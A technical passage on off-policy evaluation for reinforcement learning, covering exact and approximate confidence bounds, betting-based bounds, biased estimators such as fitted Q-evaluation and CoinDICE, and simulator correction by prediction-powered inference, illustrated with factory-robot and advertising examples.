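The evaluator may not choose the cut-off from the trajectories that go into the bound. Otherwise they could try many values and keep whichever gave the highest bound, and the proof, which treats c as a constant, would no longer apply. Thomas and colleagues split the log at random:

1. Set aside one twentieth of the trajectories, or 5,000 of the 100,000.
2. For each possible c, compute the average and variance of the truncated returns in this small set.
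3. Put them into the formula with n = 95,000 to predict the bound that the remaining trajectories will give.
4. Choose the c with the highest prediction, and compute the real bound from the other 95,000.

A poor prediction doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because a bad cut-off only makes the bound looser. In his dissertation, Thomas instead sets aside a fifth of the data, which he judges is enough to find a good cut-off and is the most that can be wasted. He calls both schemes ad hoc.

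A 2013 method by Léon Bottou and colleagues also limits large weights, but it sets every weight at or above the fifth-largest to zero. Its bound is only approximate because it takes this threshold from the same data used to compute the bound. The bound was also looser than the one from truncation in all of Thomas's gridworld experiments, even when both methods used the same importance-sampling estimator.

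### The advertising test

In the 2015 study, Thomas and colleagues also tried a problem closer to a business decision. They built a simulator from visitor data on a large company's website. At each of up to 20 visits, a policy chose between two groups of advertisements, and a click earned a reward of 1. When the policy chose at random, only about 0.38% of visits produced a click, so most trajectories had a return of zero.

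In simulations of a million trajectories each, the existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one earned about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the existing policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, barely above the baseline. The researchers considered this improvement too small to justify the cost of switching, so they collected 3 million more trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator for a million trajectories. The bound from all 6 million was about 0.081, whereas Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

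The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so millions of trajectories were realistic. A hospital with 3,000 admissions would have too little data to use the method this way. The number of trajectories needed varies a lot between problems, though. In a later test with another company's data and at most ten visits per user, Thomas needed only 100,000 trajectories to show an improvement. The lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, compared with its true rate of 0.496% and the existing policy's 0.432%.

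Computing the bound three times, as in the first test, weakens the guarantee. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high could reach 15%. The researchers also plotted the confidence level for every possible baseline, from severe loss to large improvement. The plot helps show the risks, but the guarantee covers each point separately and not the whole curve at once.

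### Approximate bounds

Exact bounds are often much looser than necessary. In Thomas's experiments, the exact 95% lower bounds almost never exceeded the policy's true performance, although doing so 5% of the time would have been acceptable. Evaluators with less data often use an approximate method instead.

*Student's t bound* assumes that the average estimate has a normal distribution, and allows for having estimated the standard deviation S from the data:

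L = X̄ − t × S/√n

The multiplier t is 1.729 for 20 trajectories and approaches 1.645 as n grows. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), which used all these methods for advertising at Adobe, calls the normality assumption false but reasonable.

The other common choice is to bootstrap the weighted returns, usually with the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) method, which adjusts the chosen percentile for skew.

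In their policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues compared how often each bound was too high. They drew between 20 and 2,000 samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and repeated this 100,000 times for each sample size. The exact truncation bound was never too high. Student's t bound was too high less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones. BCa's error rate stayed close to 5% throughout. Thomas repeated the test in his dissertation with as few as five samples and found that BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

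Student's t bound is conservative here because the estimates have a long upper tail. If a dataset contains too many large values, the average is too high, but so is the standard deviation, which lowers the bound. With a long lower tail, a dataset with too few small values has too high an average and too low a standard deviation, so the bound can be far too high, as it was in the jamming example for datasets without a jam.

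Importance weights can produce either kind of skew from the same log. With 1,000 trajectories from the factory's 20-step example, Student's t lower bound is almost never above J if every return is 1. If every return is −1, the weighted returns have a long lower tail, and the "95%" lower bound is above J in about 73% of datasets. An evaluator who uses an approximate bound should therefore shift the returns to be non-negative before weighting them. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because a resampled dataset can't contain a heavily weighted trajectory that is missing from the log.

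Sample size alone is a poor guide to whether the normal approximation is safe. Thomas mentions the common advice that an average is close to normally distributed with about 30 or more observations, and considers the assumption of normality quite reasonable with hundreds of thousands of trajectories. But in the 20-step example, 100,000 trajectories were only about as informative as five runs of the new policy.

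BCa gave the tightest bounds in Thomas's experiments when he combined it with a form of weighted importance sampling, which is biased. But in one gridworld, where the target policy was worse than the behaviour policy, these bounds averaged above J when there were few trajectories. With a single trajectory, weighted importance sampling returns the behaviour policy's own return, so small datasets pull the estimate towards the behaviour policy's performance. Thomas argues that this does little harm if the baseline is the behaviour policy, since a lower bound on the behaviour policy's return won't make the new policy look better than the behaviour policy. The argument fails if the baseline is lower, for example because the factory would accept a slightly worse policy that is cheaper to run.

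### Betting against a low success rate

Thomas and colleagues recomputed their bound as data came in, and engineers testing a robot will want to do the same. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed bounds that stay valid when recomputed this way, based on the idea of a gambler who bets that the mean is higher than some value.

To see how it works, suppose the factory wants to rule out a success rate of 0.70 or less. The evaluator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on success before each attempt. A success multiplies the money by 8/7 and a failure multiplies it by 2/3. If the true rate is 0.70, the bet is fair, because

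0.70 × 8/7 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 1

At any lower rate, the evaluator loses money on average. Getting rich is therefore evidence that the rate is above 0.70. In general, for a candidate mean m, each observation X multiplies the money by

1 + λ(X − m)

where λ sets the size of the bet. (In the factory example, λ is 10/21.) The evaluator may change λ as the test goes on but has to fix it before seeing the next observation. If the money reaches 1/δ, the evaluator rules out m. The lower confidence bound is the smallest m that is still standing.

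The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which strengthens Markov's inequality to cover every moment rather than one chosen in advance. If the expected amount of money never grows, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The factory can therefore check after every attempt and stop as soon as the evaluator has $20. If the new policy is no better than the old controller, the chance of this happening is at most 5%, however long the test runs. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call a series of intervals with this property a *confidence sequence*.

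If the new policy's success rate is 0.80, these bets bring the balance to $20 after about 120 attempts on average. A fixed-length test needed 138 attempts for a 90% chance of passing. Choosing bets this good depends on knowing the true rate, so in practice evaluators adjust the bets to the results so far, which requires some extra attempts.

Betting also suits weighted returns. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes that it gives a valid one-sided test for any non-negative observations, even if they have no upper limit. As long as λ is at most 1/m, the money can't become negative, and a huge weighted return multiplies it by a large number. In the factory's 20-step log, a constant λ of 0.0003 typically gives a lower bound of about 0.57 from 100,000 trajectories, compared with 0.31 for truncation. Unlike truncation, betting doesn't require the evaluator to choose a cut-off.

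The observations do not have to be independent, as long as each has mean J given everything that came before it. This covers behaviour policy search, where the policy that collects one batch depends on the results of earlier batches.

### Tighter exact bounds from 2025 and 2026

Betting bounds used to be wider than the normal approximation even in very large samples. One reason is that they used strategies designed for continuous monitoring, which are wasteful if the evaluator only looks once, at the end. *STaR-Bets* (2025) designs its bets for a fixed sample size and recalculates the target as the data come in. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) bases each bet on how much money the evaluator has, how much is needed, and how many observations remain. For independent observations with the same distribution, the width of its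 interval approaches that of the normal interval as n grows. The interval keeps an exact guarantee at every sample size, even when later observations depend on earlier ones, but the evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance.

For independent trajectories there is an even simpler method, which Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 without a complete proof. The recipe for a lower bound on non-negative estimates is short:

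1. Add a single zero to the n estimates.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that add up to 1, with every such set equally likely, and compute the weighted average.
3. Repeat many times and take the 5th percentile of the averages (for δ = 0.05).

This closely resembles a bootstrap, except for the added zero, which represents bad outcomes that the data might have missed. If the smallest possible return isn't zero, the evaluator adds that value instead. With 100 jam-free attempts and a worst possible return of −49, the bound is −0.48, almost the same as the −0.50 from the rule of three. The ordinary bootstrap would give 1.00.

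*An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proves that the method is valid at every sample size. The observations must be independent, but they can have different distributions and need no upper bound. The proof therefore covers a log from several fixed behaviour policies, but not behaviour policy search, where betting is the safer choice.

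*Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gaffke's test is never weaker than a test that bets a constant amount, even if the evaluator picks the best amount in hindsight. In the paper's simulations with bounded data, Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those compared. "Inadmissible" means that another valid test is sometimes stronger and never weaker, but Ming and colleagues say that this does not yet give a generally useful tighter interval. For the easy case of 1,000 graded runs, Gaffke's bound is about 0.789, compared with 0.790 for the normal approximation.

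Whether a policy passes can depend on the choice of bound. The table shows the results of several methods for 80 successes in 100 supervised attempts, with a baseline of 0.70 and δ = 0.05. For success-or-failure data, Gaffke's method gives the same bound as the Clopper–Pearson interval, a classical method based on exact binomial probabilities.

| Method | Lower bound | Passes? | Exact guarantee? |
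|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.604 | No | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.678 | No | Yes |
| Best constant bet | 0.691 | No | Yes |
| Gaffke (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| Normal approximation | 0.734 | Yes | No |

The empirical Bernstein bound is the lowest because the success-or-failure outcomes have high variance and the bound's final term is still large at n = 100. The evaluator has to choose a method before seeing the bounds, since picking the highest one afterwards would raise the error rate above δ.

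Gaffke's method also works when attempts can earn partial credit. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) gives a version for outcomes with a few known values, such as 0 for a dropped part, 0.5 for a badly placed one and 1 for a success. This version draws one random weight per value, based on how many attempts had that value, instead of one per attempt.

For logged one-step decisions, *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) uses betting to bound a policy's value without assuming any limit on the probability ratios. The economics survey mentions another approach that smooths large ratios with a logarithm instead of cutting them off. This approach's bounds also hold when the evaluator uses the same data to select the policy, so the factory would not need to set aside separate trajectories for the final test.

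## Biased estimators and when their intervals can be trusted

The exact bounds in the previous section require estimates whose expected value is at most J. Some evaluators can't get a useful bound that way. A hospital may not know the probabilities behind its doctors' choices, and the effective sample size of a 20-step log can be close to 1. The alternative is an estimator that has some bias but varies much less. An interval around it may still be reliable, depending on where the bias comes from, whether it shrinks with more data, and whether it makes the estimate too high or too low.

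| Estimator | Source of the bias | Does it fade with more data? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Errors in later values carry back to earlier ones | Only if the regression can represent the true values and the log covers the target policy's actions | Either |
| Learned model | Guesses about untried actions, or a model of the wrong form | The wrong form never fades | Either, but downward if the guesses are pessimistic |
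| Weighted importance sampling | Dividing by a random sum of weights | Yes, but slowly if a few trajectories carry most of the weight | Towards the behaviour policy's value |
| Clipped weights | Shrinking the largest weights | Yes, if the limit rises with the amount of data | Downward if returns are non-negative |
| Estimated action probabilities | Using the same data to set the weights and to apply them | Yes, if the probability model has the right form | Either |

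### Fitted Q-evaluation and learned models

Fitted Q-evaluation learns Q(s, a), the return that the target policy would earn after action a in state s. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a guess, such as Q = 0 everywhere.
2. For each logged step, add the reward to the current Q of the next state, averaged over the target policy's actions there.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these sums from the state and action, and use it as the new Q.
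4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q settles, then average it over the starting states and the target policy's first actions.

This method doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities or multiply importance weights along the trajectory. But each regression is trained on the output of the one before, so errors accumulate. If every fit adds an overestimate of 0.005, the estimate of J for a 20-step task is 0.10 too high.

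An evaluator can instead use the log to estimate how often each action leads to each next state, then simulate the target policy in this learned model. Kostrikov and Nachum treat the two approaches as one because they are mathematically equivalent when both tabulate what the log contains.

Even a model of the right form can be biased in small samples. Suppose a robot retries a grip until it succeeds, each try costs 1, and the true success rate is 50%, so J = −2. The model estimates the success rate p from the log and predicts a return of −1/p. Underestimating p changes this prediction more than overestimating it by the same amount, so the prediction is too low on average. It averages about −2.12 with 20 logged tries and about −2.03 with 80. This kind of bias is fairly harmless because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error.

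Hanna and colleagues' paper on bootstrapping with models describes two more serious sources of bias. The first arises when the log has no data for some action in some state, so the evaluator has to assume what would happen. A pessimistic assumption usually makes the estimate too low. The second is a model class that doesn't include the real environment, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The estimate then converges to the wrong value.

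### Weighted importance sampling and clipped weights

With little data, weighted importance sampling mostly reflects the behaviour policy's value. As data accumulate, its average moves towards the target policy's value, sometimes slowly. Suppose that in the factory's 20-step log, a fast step earns 0.05 with probability 0.8 and a slow step earns 0.05 with probability 0.5. The old controller's expected return is then 0.65, and the new policy's is 0.77 because it prefers the fast motion. The weighted estimate averages 0.65 with one trajectory, about 0.70 with ten, and only about 0.75 with 1,000. Here it errs on the safe side by underestimating the new policy, but it would be too high if the new policy were worse than the old one.

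Clipping limits the weights directly. The truncation in the previous section used a cut-off on the weighted return. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, study a smoother version for one-step decisions:

weight = target probability / (behaviour probability + λ)

No weight can exceed 1/λ. λ is set to 1/√n, where n is the number of decisions, so with 10,000 decisions it is 0.01. An action that the behaviour policy took half the time then loses about 2% of its weight, while an action it took 1% of the time loses half.

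With this choice of λ, the bias shrinks to zero at the same rate as the standard error, so the coverage of an ordinary two-sided interval never approaches the stated level. A lower bound stays valid if rewards are non-negative.

### Why estimated probabilities can beat the true ones

Evaluators who don't know the behaviour policy's probabilities have to estimate them. This can even give a more accurate result than using the true probabilities.

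In the earlier one-step example, the old controller tosses a fair coin to choose between a fast and a slow motion, the new policy is fast with probability 0.9, and J = 0.77. Suppose a log of 100 attempts contains 56 fast ones. With the true probability of 0.5, each fast attempt gets a weight of 1.8, and the estimate averages 0.85 over logs with this split because they contain too many fast attempts. With the observed share of 0.56, the weight is 0.9/0.56 = 1.61, so fast attempts make up 90% of the total weight and the average is 0.77. Using the observed share corrects for the chance imbalance between fast and slow attempts, which reduces the standard deviation per attempt from 0.84 to 0.51, the same as for a doubly robust estimate with a correct model.

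In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain this and a more surprising result. Even when the behaviour policy depends only on the current state, estimating its probabilities from the current state and several earlier ones can reduce the variance further. They show that the estimation works like a control variate, and that a longer history lets it cancel more noise.

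The cost is bias in small samples. In their formula for the mean squared error, the main term is a variance that shrinks like 1/n. The extra term that covers the bias is at most a constant times

(k + 1) × C^(2T) × R² / (n^1.5 × ε²)

where k is the number of earlier steps in the history, C the largest single-step probability ratio, T the last step, R the largest reward and ε the smallest action probability. The extra term shrinks faster than the variance as n grows, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. With C = 1.8, ten more steps multiply this limit by about 127,000.

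The benefit also depends on the estimator. With enough data, a longer history lowers the variance of ordinary and per-decision importance sampling, and of doubly robust estimates with a wrong value model. If the value model is right, a longer history doesn't change the variance of doubly robust estimates. It increases the variance of estimates that use weights based on how often each policy visits a state. Zhou and colleagues saw the expected pattern in 50 simulations of balancing a pole on a cart, including larger biases when they estimated the probabilities.

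The method is a good choice for computing intervals when the log contains many short trajectories, but it is risky when there are only a few long ones. The exact bounds of the previous section do not apply to it, because each weight depends on the whole log, which makes the weighted returns dependent on one another.

### The case against insisting on unbiasedness

Kostrikov and Nachum argue that risky applications need an accurate interval, not an unbiased estimator, and that with such an interval "the bias of a single point estimate is irrelevant". Statisticians have long used the resampling bootstrap to build intervals around biased estimates, so an evaluator could apply it to fitted Q-evaluation or a learned model.

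Their version can correct some bias as well as measure the spread. The evaluator computes Ĵ from the log, recomputes it on many resampled logs, and subtracts Ĵ from each new estimate. The interval runs from Ĵ minus a high percentile of these differences to Ĵ minus a low one. If the log in the retry example has 10 successes in 20 tries, then Ĵ = −2.00. The resampled estimates average about −2.12, 0.12 below Ĵ. The procedure shifts the interval up, on the assumption that Ĵ is too low by a similar amount.

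Kostrikov and Nachum prove that, if rewards are bounded, the coverage of a 1 − α interval differs from 1 − α by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. The theorem depends on two conditions:

- **Enough data.** The guarantee applies only in the limit. At any finite n they expect the intervals to be too narrow. In the extreme case of a single observation, every resampled log is identical and the interval has no width at all.
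- **Coverage of states and actions.** There must be some fixed ε above zero such that every state-action pair the target policy can reach makes up more than a share ε of the data distribution.

The proof relies on the second condition, under which the estimator would be exactly right with infinite data. The theorem therefore requires consistency rather than unbiasedness, and it does not cover a model of the wrong form.

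The second condition is necessary because the resampling bootstrap only works if a small change in the data causes a small change in the estimate. Suppose a log of 1,000 attempts includes one attempt with suction, which succeeded, and the evaluator assumes a 50% success rate for untried actions. The estimated success rate for suction is 50% in the roughly 37% of resampled logs that omit that attempt, and 100% in the rest. If the real rate is 30%, more resampling won't reveal it.

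With finitely many states and actions, the condition means that the behaviour policy has some chance of doing anything the target policy might do. With continuous ones, such as joint angles, any exact state has a probability of practically zero. Kostrikov and Nachum admit that the condition is then "almost never satisfied". They also prove that a weaker, more common condition isn't enough. That condition limits the ratio between how often the target policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data.

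### Their remedies and measured coverage

To make the estimate change smoothly, Kostrikov and Nachum mix the observed data with a fixed prior guess:

estimate = (share × observed average + κ × prior guess) / (share + κ)

where "share" is the state-action pair's share of the log. With this change, the resampling bootstrap has the right coverage in the limit whether or not the log covers the target policy's actions. But it covers the value of the smoothed problem, which is not J. If suction makes up 1% of the log, κ is 0.01, the prior guess is 50% and the true rate is 90%, the estimate converges to 70%. The remedy therefore brings back a permanent bias, and its direction depends on the guess. For neural networks they use weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that has a similar smoothing effect.

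One method widens intervals that are too narrow by adding two altered copies of each logged step, one with a higher reward and one with a lower reward. It changes the reward by a quarter of the standard deviation of the rewards. This raises the overall variance of the rewards by only about 4%, but it also adds variation in states where every logged reward was the same. A larger amount of noise would be enough to make up for the missing width, but at the discount factor used, 0.999, it would be more than 1,200 times the largest possible reward. The choice of a quarter of the standard deviation therefore relies on experience instead of proof.

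They measured coverage on Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent slips at random, using 200 datasets per setting. Without added noise, coverage was close to the stated level for large datasets but far too low with fewer than 50 trajectories. With added noise, it was close to the stated level even for small datasets, and usually slightly above it. Most of the importance-sampling intervals they compared were much too narrow or much too wide.

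The evidence for continuous problems is weaker. Kostrikov and Nachum tested three simulated robots with five random seeds each. Even if all five intervals for a robot contained the true value, that would be consistent with a true coverage of only 55%. With ten trajectories, the intervals from fitted Q-evaluation often missed the true value, especially for a reaching arm. Without weight decay, some intervals were so far off that they fell outside the plot. The learned model's intervals missed the true value for one of the running robots. Kostrikov and Nachum attribute this to the strong regularisation it needed, and they call their solutions "not fool-proof".

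They also resampled single steps, as if each were an independent observation, but steps from the same trajectory depend on each other. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* shows that in a grid problem with a cliff, resampling steps separately gave a badly distorted estimate of the error distribution, while resampling whole trajectories came close to the true one. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022), which extends the theory to models such as neural networks, also resamples whole trajectories.

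### Bootstrapping with a right and a wrong model

Hanna and colleagues compared two methods with earlier bounds that bootstrap importance-sampling estimates. The first method bootstraps the learned model's prediction. The second bootstraps a *weighted doubly robust* estimate, which uses the model as a control variate for weighted importance sampling. This estimate is biased towards the behaviour policy's value when there is little data, but it converges to J as data accumulates, even if the model is wrong.

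They tested 95% lower bounds on mountain car and on CliffWorld, a continuous problem in which an agent steers around cliffs. They computed each bound from 2,000 resampled logs. To measure how often a bound was too high, they repeated the procedure 400 times on mountain car and 100 times on CliffWorld, and compared the bounds with true values taken from a million runs of each target policy.

In mountain car, both methods approached the true value with less data than the importance-sampling bounds, although with the smallest datasets a per-decision form of weighted importance sampling gave a tighter bound than the learned model. In the model, an action with no data leaves the car where it is. This made the estimates pessimistic, because a stuck car keeps losing 1 per step. Both new methods had error rates well below the permitted 5%, except with only two trajectories, when every method could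 exceed it.

CliffWorld's real dynamics are linear with random noise. When Hanna and colleagues fitted a linear model, the bounds were tight from the start. They also fitted a polynomial model and deliberately left out the linear terms, so it could never match the environment. With this model, the model-based bound quickly settled at a value that was too low. The weighted doubly robust bound kept improving, but for smaller datasets the wrong model made it worse than using no model. Error rates stayed near 5% throughout, although with 100 repetitions these estimates are only accurate to within about two percentage points either way.

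The wrong model was safe here only because it happened to underestimate J. A model that ignores friction, for example, may predict that a robot reaches its goal faster than it really does. The bound would then settle above J, and resampling would not reveal the error.

### A limit on model bias that is too loose to use

If Hanna and colleagues could limit the model's bias, they could subtract the limit from the bound. They prove that

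|bias| ≤ 2√2 × largest possible return × √D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real trajectories and the model's trajectories under the target policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. For a fairly accurate model with D = 0.01 and returns between 0 and 1, the formula allows a bias of 0.28. A sharper form of the same argument gives 0.07, but even that would use up most of the difference between a baseline of 0.70 and a new policy at 0.80. To get the original limit down to 0.02, D would have to be 0.00005.

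Hanna and colleagues consider the limit on bias too loose to subtract, since the real bias may be much smaller. Instead, they use it as a guide to when a model is likely to be biased. The evaluator tests the model's predictions on held-out trajectories and applies importance weights to the errors, so that situations the target policy would often encounter count for more.

| Situation | Suggested method |
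|---|---|
| The model predicts held-out data well | Bootstrap the model's prediction |
| Model quality is unknown, or the environment is hard to model | Bootstrap the weighted doubly robust estimate |
| The model has high error | Bootstrap importance-sampling estimates, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Safety requires a strict guarantee and there are enough data | Use an exact bound |
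| The target policy is deterministic, or the behaviour policy is unknown | Bootstrap the model's prediction |

The last row, which covers many medical applications, is the least reassuring. Hanna and colleagues recommend the model there because importance sampling is unavailable or discards nearly all the data, not because the model is likely to be right. The held-out test is also weaker in these cases, since its weights require the same action probabilities that importance sampling needs.

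### Regenerating trajectories from a model

Wang and colleagues use a learned model differently, to simulate new logs. They estimate the transition probabilities from the original log, simulate a log of the same size under the behaviour policy, and compute the value-bootstrapping estimate on it. They repeat the simulation and calculation many times and derive the interval from the spread of the results around the original estimate. Since the model can be estimated from individual transitions, the original log can include fragments of trajectories, which an evaluator can't use when resampling complete trajectories.

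The proof that the intervals have correct coverage in large samples assumes that the states and actions are finite in number, that the current state contains everything relevant from the past, and that at each step the behaviour policy has some chance of reaching every state-action pair the target policy uses. It does not require the estimator to be unbiased.

The method worked well in a problem with two states and ten steps. With 100 trajectories from another policy, its 95% intervals covered the true value 93% of the time and had an average width of 1.36. Resampling whole trajectories gave 92% coverage and a width of 1.53. The results were much worse on a grid where the penalty is 50 for falling off a cliff and 1 for every other move, even though the behaviour policy had an exploration rate of only 10%. Each row of the table comes from 100 datasets.

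| Trajectories | Coverage, regenerated | Average width, regenerated | Coverage, whole trajectories | Average width, whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |

With 50 trajectories, the intervals from regenerated data were very wide on average and still missed the true value 28% of the time. A model fitted to a small log can't regenerate a transition that the log doesn't contain. With 200 trajectories, the intervals had a reasonable width, and an evaluator could not have told from them that their coverage was 88%. Resampling whole trajectories was safer until the log reached about 500 trajectories.

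### Bounds that calculate the bias

The methods so far rely on the bias becoming small. Some others explicitly allow for it, which works best when the evaluator controls the source of the bias.

Kuzborskij and colleagues do this for weighted importance sampling, which they call self-normalised. Their lower bound has the form

L = B × (Ĵ − ε) − √(x / (2n))

and holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x). The margin ε covers the random variation of the estimate, and the last term allows for the particular situations that happened to be in the log. The factor B, which is at most 1, accounts for the bias. The evaluator finds B by simulation, redrawing the actions from the behaviour policy for each logged situation and seeing how much the sum of the weights varies. This requires no rewards and no model of the environment. For one-step decisions with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, B is about 0.976 with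 100 decisions and 0.998 with 1,000.

In place of unbiasedness, the proof assumes known behaviour probabilities, independent one-step decisions, and exactly one correct action in each situation, with a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others. Kuzborskij and colleagues describe an extension to longer trajectories as future work. (They also had to correct a mistake in the original proof of the bias term, though their experimental results did not change.)

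In the main test, 10,000 logged decisions carried about as much information as 655 decisions from the target policy. The bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions, and for error probabilities of 10% or less it was tighter than the three alternatives with a finite-sample guarantee. A fourth method, based on large-sample theory, gave bounds very close to the true value, but at strict confidence levels they exceeded it more often than allowed.

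The self-normalised bound isn't always the best choice. Suppose exactly one of the factory's two motions works for each part, and the fast one works for 80% of parts. With 10,000 logged attempts and δ = 0.05, the self-normalised bound is about 0.11 below its estimate, while the empirical Bernstein bound is about 0.025 below the ordinary, unbiased estimate. Self-normalisation is more useful when a few weights could be very large.

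The evaluator can also calculate an allowance for the bias from the smoothed weights described earlier. Smoothing reduces an action's weight by the fraction λ/(behaviour probability + λ). If rewards are at most 1, the total bias can't exceed the average of this fraction over the target policy's actions, which is about 0.02 in the factory example with λ = 0.01. The evaluator has to raise the upper end of a two-sided interval by this amount.

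### Searching for every plausible value function

In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) look for all the value functions compatible with the log and report the lowest and highest J among them, rather than relying on a single estimate of Q.

The true Q satisfies the Bellman equation, so its value for a state and action equals the average reward plus the discounted average value of what follows. A candidate Q can be tested by averaging the squared difference between the two sides over the logged steps, but this test penalises even the correct function for randomness in the environment. Suppose an action leads to a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true value is 0.5, yet every squared difference is 0.25. An evaluator who minimises the average squared difference may therefore choose a wrong function because it makes the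 outcomes look less random.

Removing this error directly would require two independent outcomes from the same state and action, which a log rarely contains. Feng and colleagues instead multiply the differences from pairs of logged steps, giving more weight to pairs with similar states and actions. For the true Q, chance differences at separate steps cancel on average, while a consistent error in a wrong candidate does not. A concentration inequality gives a threshold that the true Q meets with high probability. The lower bound on J is the smallest value that any candidate meeting the threshold assigns to the starting states, minus a small margin for error in sampling those states.

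This method does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities or products of importance weights. It relies on the assumption that the true Q belongs to the set of functions being searched, instead of on unbiasedness. The evaluator chooses this set, which affects the width of the interval. In tests on two simulated control problems, with 50 repetitions each, intervals became tighter when Feng and colleagues used fewer features to describe Q. They warn that using fewer features also increases the risk of excluding the true function. A narrow interval may therefore result only from a strong assumption about Q.

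An evaluator who already has a fitted Q can check it with the same test. If Q fails, the method finds the smallest correction that would make it pass. This can expose bias without new trials, but only bias that a function in the chosen set can correct.

### Reweighting the log with CoinDICE

Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, build an interval from how much the estimate could change if the log had been slightly different. The method starts with equal weights on all logged steps, then shifts them to find the lowest and highest possible estimates, which are the ends of the interval. For a 95% interval, the permitted distance from equal weights is 3.84/n, where n is the number of logged steps, so it shrinks as data accumulate. The method also estimates how often the target policy would visit each state, requiring visits to match starts and arrivals from other states.

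With many states, the evaluator can check that requirement only approximately, through a limited set of features. The coverage guarantee assumes that these features can represent the true Q exactly, that the logged steps are independent, and that the underlying optimisation problem has a single solution. It holds only in the limit as the data grow. Dai and colleagues also derived a finite-sample version, but found it too conservative and tested the large-sample one.

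They prove that if the features are inadequate, the method converges to a number at or above the true value, and the excess is at most twice the largest error of the best approximation to Q. Imperfect features can therefore make a policy look better than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to deploy it. If the evaluator knows that the best approximation is never off by more than 0.02, they can subtract 0.04 from the lower bound. Usually they don't know this, because they would need to know the true Q.

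The intervals were narrower than those from importance sampling, and their coverage was closer to the stated level, on a two-action problem, Frozen Lake and a grid-based taxi problem, each repeated 200 times. Coverage was worse on a simulated reaching arm, where Q was a neural network and the log had 25 trajectories. Dai and colleagues suspect the optimisation didn't fully converge.

That last test is also weaker than it looks, because Dai and colleagues compared the intervals with the median prediction of a large group of networks trained on logged data, not with the arm's real performance. They did this to allow for the network's approximation error, but if all the networks overestimate the return by the same amount, an interval can contain their median and still miss J.

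## Correcting a simulator or learned model with real trials

The biased estimators in the previous section rely on assumptions about a learned model, and an evaluator usually can't check those assumptions from the log. If the factory can run the new policy even a few dozen times, it can measure the model's error instead of assuming a limit on it. For example, an engineer could run the policy on 60 parts, simulate it from the same 60 starting positions, and subtract the average simulated result from the average real one. Adding that difference to the average from a much larger set of simulated runs corrects the simulator's bias.

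This is called *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for fields such as astronomy and proteomics, where measurements are hard to obtain and machine-learned predictions are easy to produce. The confidence intervals are valid whatever algorithm makes the predictions.

### Adding back the simulator's average error

Write Y for the real outcome of an attempt and f for the simulated outcome from the same starting position. With N simulated attempts and n pairs, the estimate is

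Ĵ = average of f over the N simulations + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs

Its expected value is

E[f] + (J − E[f]) = J

The estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is, because the simulator's average, E[f], cancels. This holds only if the pairs and the extra simulations have the same mix of starting positions, since otherwise E[f] differs between the two terms. It also requires that the engineer did not tune the simulator to match the same 60 real outcomes.

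The simulator's quality affects only the variance. If the extra simulations are independent of the pairs,

variance = (variance of f)/N + (variance of Y − f)/n

Suppose the factory runs 700 simulations, with an average score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.4. In the 60 paired trials, the real score is on average 0.15 lower than the simulated score, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, and its standard error is √(0.4²/700 + 0.3²/60) = 0.042. For comparison, suppose the 60 real scores alone also average 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

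| Data used | Estimate (95% interval) | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 700 simulations | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 60 real trials | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 700 simulations corrected by 60 pairs | 0.65 ± 0.08 | 0.58 |

Against the old controller's baseline of 0.70, an evaluator who trusted the simulator would approve the new policy. The simulator's interval is the narrowest of the three, but it is centered on the wrong value. The error is clear from the pairs, where the gap of 0.15 is almost four standard errors.

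Pairing makes the gap easier to measure because a heavy part or an awkward angle tends to lower both scores in a pair, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. With 60 real attempts and 60 unrelated simulated ones, the standard error of the gap would be 0.078, twice the 0.039 from the pairs.

The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 117 real attempts. Even an unlimited number of simulations would only reduce the margin from 0.081 to 0.076, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 pairs.

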